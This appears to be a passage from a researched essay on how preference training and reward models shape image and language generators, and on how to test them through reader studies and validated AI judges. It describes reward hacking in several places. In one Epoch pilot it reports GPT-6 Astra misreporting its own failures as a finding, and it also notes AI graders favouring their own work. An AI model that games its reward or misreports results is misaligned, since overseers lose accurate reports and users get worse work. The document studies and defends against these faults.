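The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It puts the real boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the boost disappears as new votes come in. It has promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

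New votes correct for luck, but not for a version that voters prefer because of its length or tone. LMArena thinks it is good to help developers find their best model. The programmer Simon Willison objected to the site's first reply, arguing that the policy encourages developers to game the ranking.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on increasing amounts of Arena data. Their win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena points out that a language model, not people, judges ArenaHard. The result is therefore weak evidence about scores on the Arena itself, but it is another case in which training on preference data raised a preference score much more than it raised task performance.

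### Developers who felt faster

Researchers can also compare a user's opinion of a tool with what the user gets done. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this in the first half of 2025 with experienced developers working on open-source projects they already knew. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) reports 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers listed real tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Most used the editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5, according to the newsletter Platformer.

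In METR's trial, developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). The trial shows that skilled people can misjudge whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work. It can't show that preference training caused the mistake, because METR didn't compare models with and without such training.

The figure is out of date for current tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

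METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part for this reason, and 30% to 50% of the participants said it had led them to hold back tasks. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task took.

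For now, a survey has replaced the trial, though it relies on self-reports, the kind of evidence the first trial discredited. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, according to the publisher O'Reilly. These reports may be more accurate than those of 2025, since the tools have improved, but a survey can't establish that.

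Developers may have been better at judging where AI would help than how much time it would save. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speedup of 6% over all tasks, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save a lot of time.

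## What do image generators gain and lose when trained on preference scores?

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. As with language models, developers often train it to score well with a reward model.

### How a score steers a generator

Many reward models for images build on CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images, and both take the prompt into account. The aesthetic score comes from a small network that predicts how attractive an image is, using only CLIP's analysis of the image, so it can't measure whether the image shows what the user asked for.

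*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often preference-scoring programs gave the higher score to the image that people chose. Averaged over four collections of human choices, PickScore was right 69% of the time and HPSv2 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The best program, HPSv3, reached 75%. HPSv2's accuracy ranged from 83% on the test set published with it to 65% on another. No program could reach 100%, because people disagree with one another about images.

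In a common training method called GRPO, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt and the program scores each of them. If image $i$ has score $r_i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Another approach leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise used to build a particular image until its score rises.

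### Better pictures, according to other models

How much a generator gains seems to depend on how good it was before this training. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the Janus-Pro generator on several rewards. They then used GPT-4o to judge the images on prompts that require world knowledge. For example, a picture of the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should show mooncakes.

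| Generator and reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small, no further training** | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| **Small, HPSv2** | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| **Large, no further training** | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Large, HPSv2** | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| **Large, HPSv2 and object detector** | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Training on HPSv2 made the small generator's images more attractive, more realistic and more faithful to the prompt. The large generator's images also became more attractive, but they were less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt.

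*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off with FLUX.1-dev, a stronger generator. The last two columns of its results measure how well the images follow the prompt. UnifiedReward is a larger preference model that can also interpret text.

| Reward | PickScore | Aesthetic score | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No further training** | 22.42 | 6.13 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
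| **HPSv2** | 22.62 | 6.20 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| **HPSv2 and CLIP** | 22.61 | 6.25 | 61.8 | 64.9 |
| **UnifiedReward** | 22.88 | 6.31 | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| **UnifiedReward, as win rates** | 22.91 | 6.35 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| **Pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO)** | 23.02 | 6.52 | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Training with HPSv2 as the reward raised two preference scores not used in training, but made the generator worse at following prompts. Training with UnifiedReward improved both the preference scores and prompt-following, so preference training doesn't always reduce prompt-following.

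Models, not people, scored the images behind both tables. For UniGenBench, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each image met specific requirements of the prompt. Wang and colleagues compared 400 of its judgments with the majority vote of five people, and 83% matched. That is high enough to make the larger differences credible. PickScore and the aesthetic score are weaker evidence because they and HPSv2 are all built on CLIP and may share the same mistakes.

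### Rising scores and spoiled images

The figures for HPSv2 understate the damage from training for too long. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, the HPSv2 score kept rising, but the images became severely over-saturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images worsened more gradually, drifting towards an unnaturally dark style.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, using HPSv2 as the reward produced vivid colours and striking backgrounds but made objects less accurate. Rewards for showing the requested objects had nearly the opposite effect. The generator made simple scenes with the object in the middle, and the images lost variety and visual appeal.

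Training with each reward, including a combination of HPSv2 and the object detector, also produced structural errors, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training didn't remove these errors, Hong and colleagues put together 202 pairs of images with the same prompt, where only one image in each pair had an obvious artefact. They then counted how often each program scored the image without the artefact higher, with a tie counting as half.

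| Program | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aesthetic score** | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| **HPSv2** | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| **Object detector** | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| **UnifiedReward** | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| **ImageReward** | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

This is a two-alternative forced choice with the reward program as the observer. HPSv2's result corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.1, and guessing would do at least as well nearly 20% of the time. The aesthetic score did worse than guessing, by a margin that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. Training a generator on such scores does little to discourage extra limbs.

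Liu and colleagues saw a different kind of drift when they trained a generator with their own reward model, which was based on about 800,000 human comparisons. At first, the generator's scores rose on both the reward model and PickScore, which they had not used in training. Later its PickScore levelled off or fell. By training step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and turning pictures into anime or illustrations when the prompt didn't specify a style.

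In the simplest failure, reported in *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025), an existing method adjusted the starting noise for the prompt "generate an image of a fly" to raise the aesthetic score. The resulting image scored well but didn't show a fly. Rewarding darkness gave almost entirely black pictures, one of which omitted the white cat in its prompt, and rewarding small file sizes gave a nearly blank one. The generator wasn't trained in any of these cases, so a sufficiently thorough search for high scores can cause reward hacking without retraining.

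Zhai and colleagues attribute the well-known unreliability of reward models to outputs unlike the models' training data. If they are right, HPSv2's 70% accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to its accuracy on images from a generator trained against it for 160 steps.

### Two different faults

A preference score can be a poor guide either because it measures people's preferences inaccurately or because those preferences don't serve the task. More accurate preference data would help only with the first problem.

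The pictures that ignored their prompts seem to be examples of the first fault. Zhai and colleagues developed a method that also raises the aesthetic score but penalises images the original generator would be unlikely to make. Its images scored lower on average than those of the existing method, yet the 100 people in a study preferred them in 80% of comparisons. A better model of those people's preferences would therefore have scored the new method's images higher.

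The added people and anime style are harder to classify. The reward model may have picked up an accidental pattern in its data, or the people who supplied the comparisons may have liked such pictures. Liu and colleagues also report that their model tends to score an attractive image with a small mismatch to the prompt above a plainer image that follows it exactly. Someone choosing between two pictures for pleasure might do the same, but an illustrator who needs an empty street would not. Showing the late images to people would help to separate these explanations. If people disliked them, the score would be wrong about preference, but if people liked them, preference itself would be the wrong target for anyone who needs the prompt followed.

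The evidence for the second fault is clearer in radiology. In Jensen's study, radiologists rated low-dose scans above standard-dose ones but found fewer small lesions in them, so a model that predicted those ratings perfectly would have scored the scans that were worse for finding small lesions higher.

A task score can also be wrong, so rewarding a task directly is not a complete solution. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev to include specified words in its pictures, with a reward based on optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images. One piece of correct but slanted text scored only 0.50. When trained with Flow-GRPO, an existing method, the model learned to make the words large and straight, which raised the score but crowded out the rest of the picture.

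Wang and colleagues then asked 21 people to choose the best of four images in each of 20 sets. Participants could declare a tie only among the three trained versions.

| Version | OCR score | Best text | Best match to prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No further training** | 0.58 | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| **GDRO** | 0.87 | 5% | 33% | 34% |
| **Flow-GRPO** | 0.87 | 4% | 17% | 18% |
| **Flow-GRPO, trained longer** | 0.95 | 6% | 10% | 8% |
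| **Tie** | | 83% | 14% | 7% |

People almost never preferred the untrained generator's text, so training seems to have improved it. But they mostly saw no difference in text between the version that scored 0.87 and the final one, which scored 0.95, and they rarely chose the final version's images for quality.

### Comparing images instead of scoring them

*Pref-GRPO* is designed to remove one cause of the problem. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the spread of the group's scores, so it can turn trivial differences into large advantages. If four images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.302, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 give the same advantages, though the differences are 200 times larger. When the images in a group are nearly alike, the generator may therefore learn mostly from the reward model's errors.

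Pref-GRPO uses a model that compares two images at a time. The reward for each image is its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it beats. During prolonged training, the images didn't drift towards over-saturation or darkness as they had under the other rewards, and prompt-following improved the most. With eight images per group, the extra comparisons raised the time needed to compute rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step, which was manageable.

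The explanation is incomplete, though, because a generator trained on win rates can still learn from trivial differences. If a judge ranks eight images from best to worst without ties, their win rates are always 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0, and the best one gets an advantage of about 1.5, however similar the images are. Win rates do limit the benefit of exploiting a flaw in the score, since an image can't earn a larger advantage by beating the others by a wider margin.

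One experiment separated the effect of using win rates from the effect of changing the judge. Training on win rates calculated from UnifiedReward's ordinary scores greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures but raised the UniGenBench result by only 0.7 points. Replacing UnifiedReward with the pairwise judge added another 5.1 points. On this evidence, comparing images made training more stable, while most of the measured gain in prompt-following came from changing the judge. People still need to confirm that the pictures are better, since models supplied both the reward and the evaluation.

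### Using several rewards at once

Combining rewards works if each penalises the damage another causes. In Hong and colleagues' large generator, training on HPSv2 alone reduced realism and consistency, but training on HPSv2 with an object detector improved both. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, adding CLIP to HPSv2 brought prompt-following back to slightly above its starting level. Some over-saturation remained in both cases.

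In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that a generator rewarded only for getting objects, numbers and colours right often produced the requested objects with little or no background. Adding a human-preference score brought back richer scenes. It delayed such shortcuts and made them less severe, but they could still dominate after long enough training, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping training early.

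Each score also rises more slowly when the generator trains on several at once. For one of the generators, the score for correct objects reached 0.98 when it was the only reward and 0.92 when it was one of three. The preference score reached 0.36 alone and 0.31 in combination.

Hong and colleagues added a reward that targets the error the others missed. They asked a model that can describe images whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts, and refined the wording of the question using about 200 examples. The resulting ArtifactReward scored 80% on the 202 pairs. When they added it to HPSv2 in the large generator, GPT-4o's rating for realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66, while aesthetics fell from 0.65 to 0.58. This repair takes little effort and appears effective, but somebody must first notice the error.

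### Staying close to the starting model

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting version. Liang and colleagues found that it mainly slows the failure. When runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, their images had similar faults. They give no figures for this comparison. Liu and colleagues likewise report that the penalty and other limits on training delayed the drift towards people and anime.

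Zhai and colleagues' results seem more favourable, since people strongly preferred the images made with their penalty. But the team compared the two methods after the same number of training steps, when the penalised images had lower scores, so some of the advantage may come from optimising the score less. In a similar test with HPSv2 and a newer generator, people chose the penalised images in only 56% of comparisons.

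In the text-writing experiment, GDRO and Flow-GRPO both reached a score of 0.87, but people chose GDRO's images for quality almost twice as often. The training method can therefore affect how much image quality is lost in reaching a given score. GDRO learns from images that the original generator made before training began, and an extra term keeps the generator likely to produce the best of them. Either feature might explain the difference. GDRO's images also deteriorated eventually, and a KL penalty strength that worked well for placing objects caused rapid collapse when the task was writing text.

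### Medical images and reports

Developers can train medical image generators the same way, and the same two faults can then affect patients. Cone-beam CT, a 3D scan that dentists and radiotherapy teams make with a wide X-ray beam, often produces images with streaks and shading. Developers can train a network to suppress these artefacts by asking people to choose the cleaner of two versions of an image. Because these choices measure appearance rather than diagnostic value, they might not reveal that the network had removed a fine fracture line along with a streak.

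A model that writes radiology reports can learn from radiologists' choices between drafts, or from a score for how closely a draft matches an existing report. A radiologist who chooses without seeing the scan cannot check the drafts against it, just as the reward model that was not given the story could not check against the story. Comparing drafts with a radiologist's report adds some information about the patient, but a text score may penalise a harmless change of wording as heavily as a missed tumour. It also treats any mistake in the original report as correct.

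## How should a preference-trained generator be tested?

Suppose a developer has trained a model to write radiology reports by having radiologists choose between drafts. Asking other radiologists which drafts they prefer would show whether the training raised approval, but not whether the drafts were correct. A reader study can measure both. Most of its design also works for other generators of text and images, with some changes to the steps.

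### The user and the decision

A reader study needs a particular person making a particular decision. For example, a hospital pharmacist might ask a language model whether a patient can safely take two drugs together, then either act on the answer or look further. The readers should then be pharmacists with their usual amount of time and their usual reference works. Readers with less time or fewer sources would probably accept more errors than real users do.

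In such a test, the signal is a correct answer. Accepting a correct answer is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. The detectability index and the AUC measure how well pharmacists can tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

Along with those measures, investigators have to report how often the model is correct. A new reconstruction doesn't change how many patients have tumours, but preference training can change how many of a model's answers are correct. A model might be right more often after training while its remaining errors become harder to spot.

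Another group of pharmacists should answer the same questions without the model, much as the FDA recommends comparing image-marking software with unaided reading. If both groups do equally well, the model may save time but doesn't improve pharmacists' decisions.

### Fixing the truth

Investigators should determine the correct answers before anyone sees the model's output, using people who won't serve as readers. They could ask a panel of specialists to answer drug questions, and for computer programs they could write tests and withhold them from both the model and the readers. A panel that read the model's explanations first might find them as persuasive as the readers do, and its answer key would then contain the errors the test was meant to catch.

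A long answer can contain any number of errors, as a scan can contain any number of lesions, so free-response methods suit it well. Readers would mark each statement they doubted and rate how strongly they doubted it, and investigators would score the marks against the known errors. If investigators instead sort whole answers into right, partly right and wrong, they can use the information measure from *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*. It handles more than two categories, which ROC analysis does not do easily, and researchers have already applied it to language models.

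### Work with no single right answer

Nobody can write an answer key for a logo or a research plan, so investigators need some other standard.

A professional's work can serve as a standard for comparison. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people compare each result with one that a paid professional produced, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The best agent reached 2.5% when the index first appeared, and Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. A professional example makes the work easier to judge, but the verdict is still a rating, and evaluators could overlook a structural mistake in a drawing that looks as polished as the professional's.

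Some open-ended work has a measurable result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The agents could try any approach, and the investigators only had to measure how much it improved performance. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

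In other cases investigators can wait for the outcome. *Proof of Time* gives models only the evidence available before a cut-off date and has them forecast what happened afterwards, such as which papers won awards or attracted many citations. *TastyBench* measures a paper's value to the field by how quickly it gains citations. These outcomes don't depend on how persuasive a model's answer is. But citations also reflect fashion and the researchers' fame, and a developer may not be able to wait a year for them.

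The remaining option is to improve the experts' judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, with four scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all judgements afterwards. Agreement was 68% among judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, but these were less than a fifth of the total.

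Baig and colleagues also looked at why the researchers disagreed. In about a third of cases, someone misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work, which a conversation can fix. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems behave or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and more careful reading wouldn't settle those disagreements.

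The finished test contains 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with the verdict 77% of the time. The verdicts are a usable answer key, but they cover only the clearer cases, like a reader study limited to obvious tumours. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers initially had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each.

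The more basic limit is that nobody carried out the proposed research. The test carefully measures perceived quality by comparing the model's preferences with those of experts. A model that matched the experts perfectly would share any mistakes they made about which projects would succeed.

### Before and after training

Investigators should compare the same model before and after preference training, using the same prompts and settings. Two models from different companies also differ in size, training data and much else. Investigators should also test versions saved during training. Some image generators trained on preference scores deteriorated only after many steps, and a test at the end can't show when training should have stopped.

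Readers shouldn't know which version produced an answer, but they may be able to guess from its length or cheerful tone, as a radiologist can sometimes recognise a reconstruction from its texture. Removing these features would remove part of what the training changed, so investigators can instead ask readers at the end to guess which version produced each answer, and report how often the guesses were right. They can also run a second comparison in which an editor rewrites both versions' answers in the same plain style. If readers then catch more errors, the original style probably made those errors convincing.

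A radiologist can read the same patient's scan twice if a few weeks pass in between. A question is easier to remember than a scan, especially for someone who has worked out the answer, so each reader should see each question only once. For each question, half the readers can judge the earlier version's answer and the other half can judge the later version's.

The proportion of wrong answers in the test also matters. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and a user whose model is nearly always right may stop checking. If 40% of the answers in a test are wrong, readers will probably be more alert than at work. Evans and colleagues dealt with this in mammography by adding cases with known diagnoses to a hospital's normal workload. A developer could similarly add questions with known answers to the normal work of users who have agreed to it, provided someone corrects any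 wrong answer they accept before it does harm.

The readers and prompts in a test are samples, as readers and cases are in radiology. Generators add another source of variation, because a model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Investigators should therefore collect several answers to each prompt and treat them as correlated in the analysis, since they share the prompt's difficulty. The prompts should come from real requests that the developer didn't use for training.

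### Approval, correctness and discrimination

An invented example shows why the test needs more than one result. A model answers 1,000 questions before preference training and 1,000 comparable ones after it, and gets 600 right each time. Before training, readers accept 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. After training, they accept 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

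| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 600 | 600 |
| **Correct answers accepted** | 480 | 540 |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 120 | 240 |
| **Approval (all answers accepted)** | 60% | 78% |
| **Wrong share of accepted answers** | 20% | 31% |
| **Readers' decisions that were right** | 76% | 70% |
| **$d'$** | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| **AUC** | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Approval rises by 18 percentage points even though the model is no more accurate, and users act on twice as many wrong answers as before. A developer who measured only approval would call the training a success.

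Complaints would also mislead the developer. If users report only the wrong answers they notice, reports fall from 280 to 160, even though the model makes 400 errors both times. This is the generator's version of verification bias, because nobody checks the errors that fool users.

The values of $d'$ and AUC come from the formulas used earlier for radiologists. Here the hit rate is the share of correct answers that readers accepted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers they accepted. Given one correct and one wrong answer, readers would pick the correct one about 83 times in 100 before training and 77 times after it.

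Part of the change is that readers have become more willing to say yes. If their $d'$ had stayed at 1.37, accepting 90% of the correct answers would have meant accepting about 47% of the wrong ones, or 187. They accepted 240, and by the formula the additional 53 are due to a loss of discrimination.

That conclusion assumes that the evidence varies equally among correct and wrong answers. If it varied about 1.8 times as much among the correct ones, a single ROC curve would pass through both results, and a change of criterion could explain the difference between them. One accept-or-reject decision per answer can't distinguish these explanations, so readers should make the decision they would make at work and then rate their confidence in it, which gives several points on each curve. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If readers have only become too trusting, a warning might help,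 but if they can no longer tell correct answers from wrong ones, a warning would mostly make them reject more correct answers.

The 2,000 judgements also give only a rough estimate of the fall in AUC. Even if they were all independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.12, and differences between readers would widen it.

Whether users are worse off overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. After training, they accept 60 more correct answers and 120 more wrong ones. That is an improvement only if rejecting a correct answer does more than twice as much harm as accepting a wrong one, which might be true for film suggestions but is very unlikely for drug interactions.

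A fall in AUC isn't always a reason to reject the new version either. Suppose training had also raised the number of correct answers from 600 to 720, with readers still accepting 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. They would accept 648 correct answers and 168 wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 21% would be wrong, almost the same share as before training, and users would have many more correct answers. Many developers would reasonably choose that version despite its lower AUC.

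When training changes which answers are correct, the two AUCs are also calculated on different errors. Training may have removed the mistakes that were easy to spot and left the difficult ones, which would lower the AUC even if the model had not become more persuasive. Comparing how often evaluators accept answers to the questions that both versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, largely removes this problem.

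Before the test, the developer should choose the main endpoint and the largest tolerable increase in accepted errors. Otherwise the developer has three chances to find a favourable result, in approval, correctness and AUC.

### Outputs meant to please

Some outputs are meant to please the person who asked for them. If someone wants a picture for the living-room wall, a blinded vote among people like them measures task performance directly, because there is no separate fact for the voters to get wrong. Radiology has no real equivalent, since doctors order scans to learn about a patient's condition.

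The vote still has to come from the person who will use the output, after they have had time to use it. A paid annotator may choose a striking picture that the buyer would tire of within a week. The users who liked OpenAI's sycophantic update were also giving their first reaction. Investigators can ask users later whether they kept the picture or would use the model again for the same purpose.

Most outputs need to be both appealing and correct. A picture for a child's textbook should be attractive, but if the text mentions six planets, it should show six. A reply to a worried patient should be kind and also give the correct dose. Investigators can have users rate the appeal and can check the countable facts separately, without combining the two scores. In a combined score, a very kind reply with the wrong dose could beat a slightly cold one with the right dose.

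### One model, many tasks

People use language models for almost anything involving text, so no developer can run a reader study on every use. Radiology has the same problem on a much smaller scale, since a CT scanner has dozens of diagnostic uses.

A developer can start with uses that are common or dangerous, and with those where user approval is least likely to indicate correctness. Long documents are an obvious choice because users rarely check an answer against the whole text, and so are subjects the user doesn't know well. The developer should report results for each task separately, since a large gain in writing birthday messages could hide a loss in reading contracts in an overall score.

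Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about the same context as a new employee and made one attempt without human help. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

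The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that they still failed the task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the write-up could have believed it.

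One basic chart-making task was the exception, and Epoch removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch calculates from many benchmarks. The index would therefore have been little help in choosing between them for this kind of work. However, the tasks came from a single workplace, so the gap might be smaller or reversed in another.

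Even realistic tasks simplify the job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three tests of professional work, including the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as its scores on these tests rise, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job. There is a similar difference between reading test cases in a laboratory and reading patients' scans in a clinic.

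Judging outputs one at a time can also miss a fault in the whole set. If an image generator gives every user nearly the same face, each user may be satisfied with their picture. Deo and colleagues point out that task-based tests are often insensitive to a lack of variety. Investigators therefore need to look at many outputs together, particularly if the images will train other software.

### Validating an AI judge

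Three readers spending five minutes each on all 2,000 answers in the worked example would need 500 hours in total, so many developers have a language model judge the answers instead. An AI judge is a model observer, and as with the model observers in radiology, developers have to show that it agrees with people before it can replace them.

The choice of judge depends on its purpose. A judge that predicts what users will accept has to miss the same errors users miss, just as a model observer for choosing a reconstruction should miss the lesions that radiologists miss. A judge that determines which outputs are correct has to catch those errors, so one judge can't do both well. High agreement with users' votes would be a bad sign in a judge meant to detect mistakes.

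Investigators should check the judge separately on answers from before and after preference training. Suppose an AI judge recognises every correct answer, but passes 10% of the wrong answers from before training and 30% of those from after it. In the worked example, it would mark 640 answers as correct before training and 720 after, so correctness would seem to rise by eight percentage points when it hadn't changed. An overall accuracy figure for the judge would hide this error. The usual detectability index failed in much the same way on deep-learning reconstruction in Zarei and colleagues' liver study.

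*TASTE* directly compares AI judges with people. In August 2026, 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. Fable 5's top score is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models had guessed on 92 pairs, the best score would typically have been about 60% too. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, which makes it more likely that it has some real ability.

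Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. They used the standard remedy, which is to ask in both orders and average the answers, but the models that were more sensitive to order still tended to perform worse.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but the test had only 18 pairs, so this was a gain of about three pairs. Examples of human judgements helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest they often used the examples to learn which techniques particular researchers liked, which doesn't help in judging a new idea.

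AI judges may also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more. In Epoch's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. But the bias can be small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family.

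These results come from different kinds of work, so a developer can't assume that the bias will be either large or negligible. Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't replace measuring the bias on the developer's own task. One way to measure it is to show the judge pairs of human work and its own work, where people have already established that the human's is better, and count how often the judge picks its own.

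Validation is hardest on tasks where people can't judge the answers well. The UK AI Security Institute has asked researchers to build tests of reward models for such tasks (it is particularly concerned about AI systems that carry out AI research). One approach comes from radiology, where researchers insert artificial lesions into real scans. Similarly, investigators could take a proof or program known to be correct, introduce an error, and check whether the reward model scores the flawed version lower. They would know where the error is even if few people could find it unaided. But planted errors may be easier to detect than the ones a model makes after training, because training removes errors that the reward model penalizes.

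### A generator that adapts to its judge

Unlike a scanner, which produces the same image whoever reads it, a generator in training changes in whatever way raises its score, so it can end up exploiting a judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it. Radiology has some of the same problem, because developers also adjust reconstruction networks until their test scores improve, but that search is usually slower and narrower.

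A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may therefore become less accurate once a generator trains against it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but a developer could test it by having people and an AI grader score the same outputs.

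The main safeguard is to keep the final test out of training. The judge that supplies the reward shouldn't also be used to decide whether training succeeded, and neither should another judge built from the same data, because the two may make the same mistakes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed this principle in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where AI agents developed training methods to reduce faults such as deception. The agents could see their scores on some safety tests and worked to raise them. The researchers then checked the resulting models on a test the agents had not optimised for and in longer simulated conversations, and the improvements carried over.

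That result concerns faults that existing tests can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose such faults partly because an objective test, rather than fallible human judgement, would decide whether a fix worked. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is more dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors pass. A reader study can't remove that danger if nobody can establish the truth, but it can measure how often people are fooled on similar tasks with known answers.

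Test questions also become less useful with reuse. A developer who sees the results, adjusts the training and runs the same test again is gradually training on the test, even if no test question enters the training data. The FDA's advice on reusing cases matters more here, because developers can release a new version every few weeks. They can keep most of the questions secret, record every use and retire questions after a set number of tests. An AI judge can screen versions between releases, as long as people read a fresh sample before each release and the developer compares their verdicts with the judge's.
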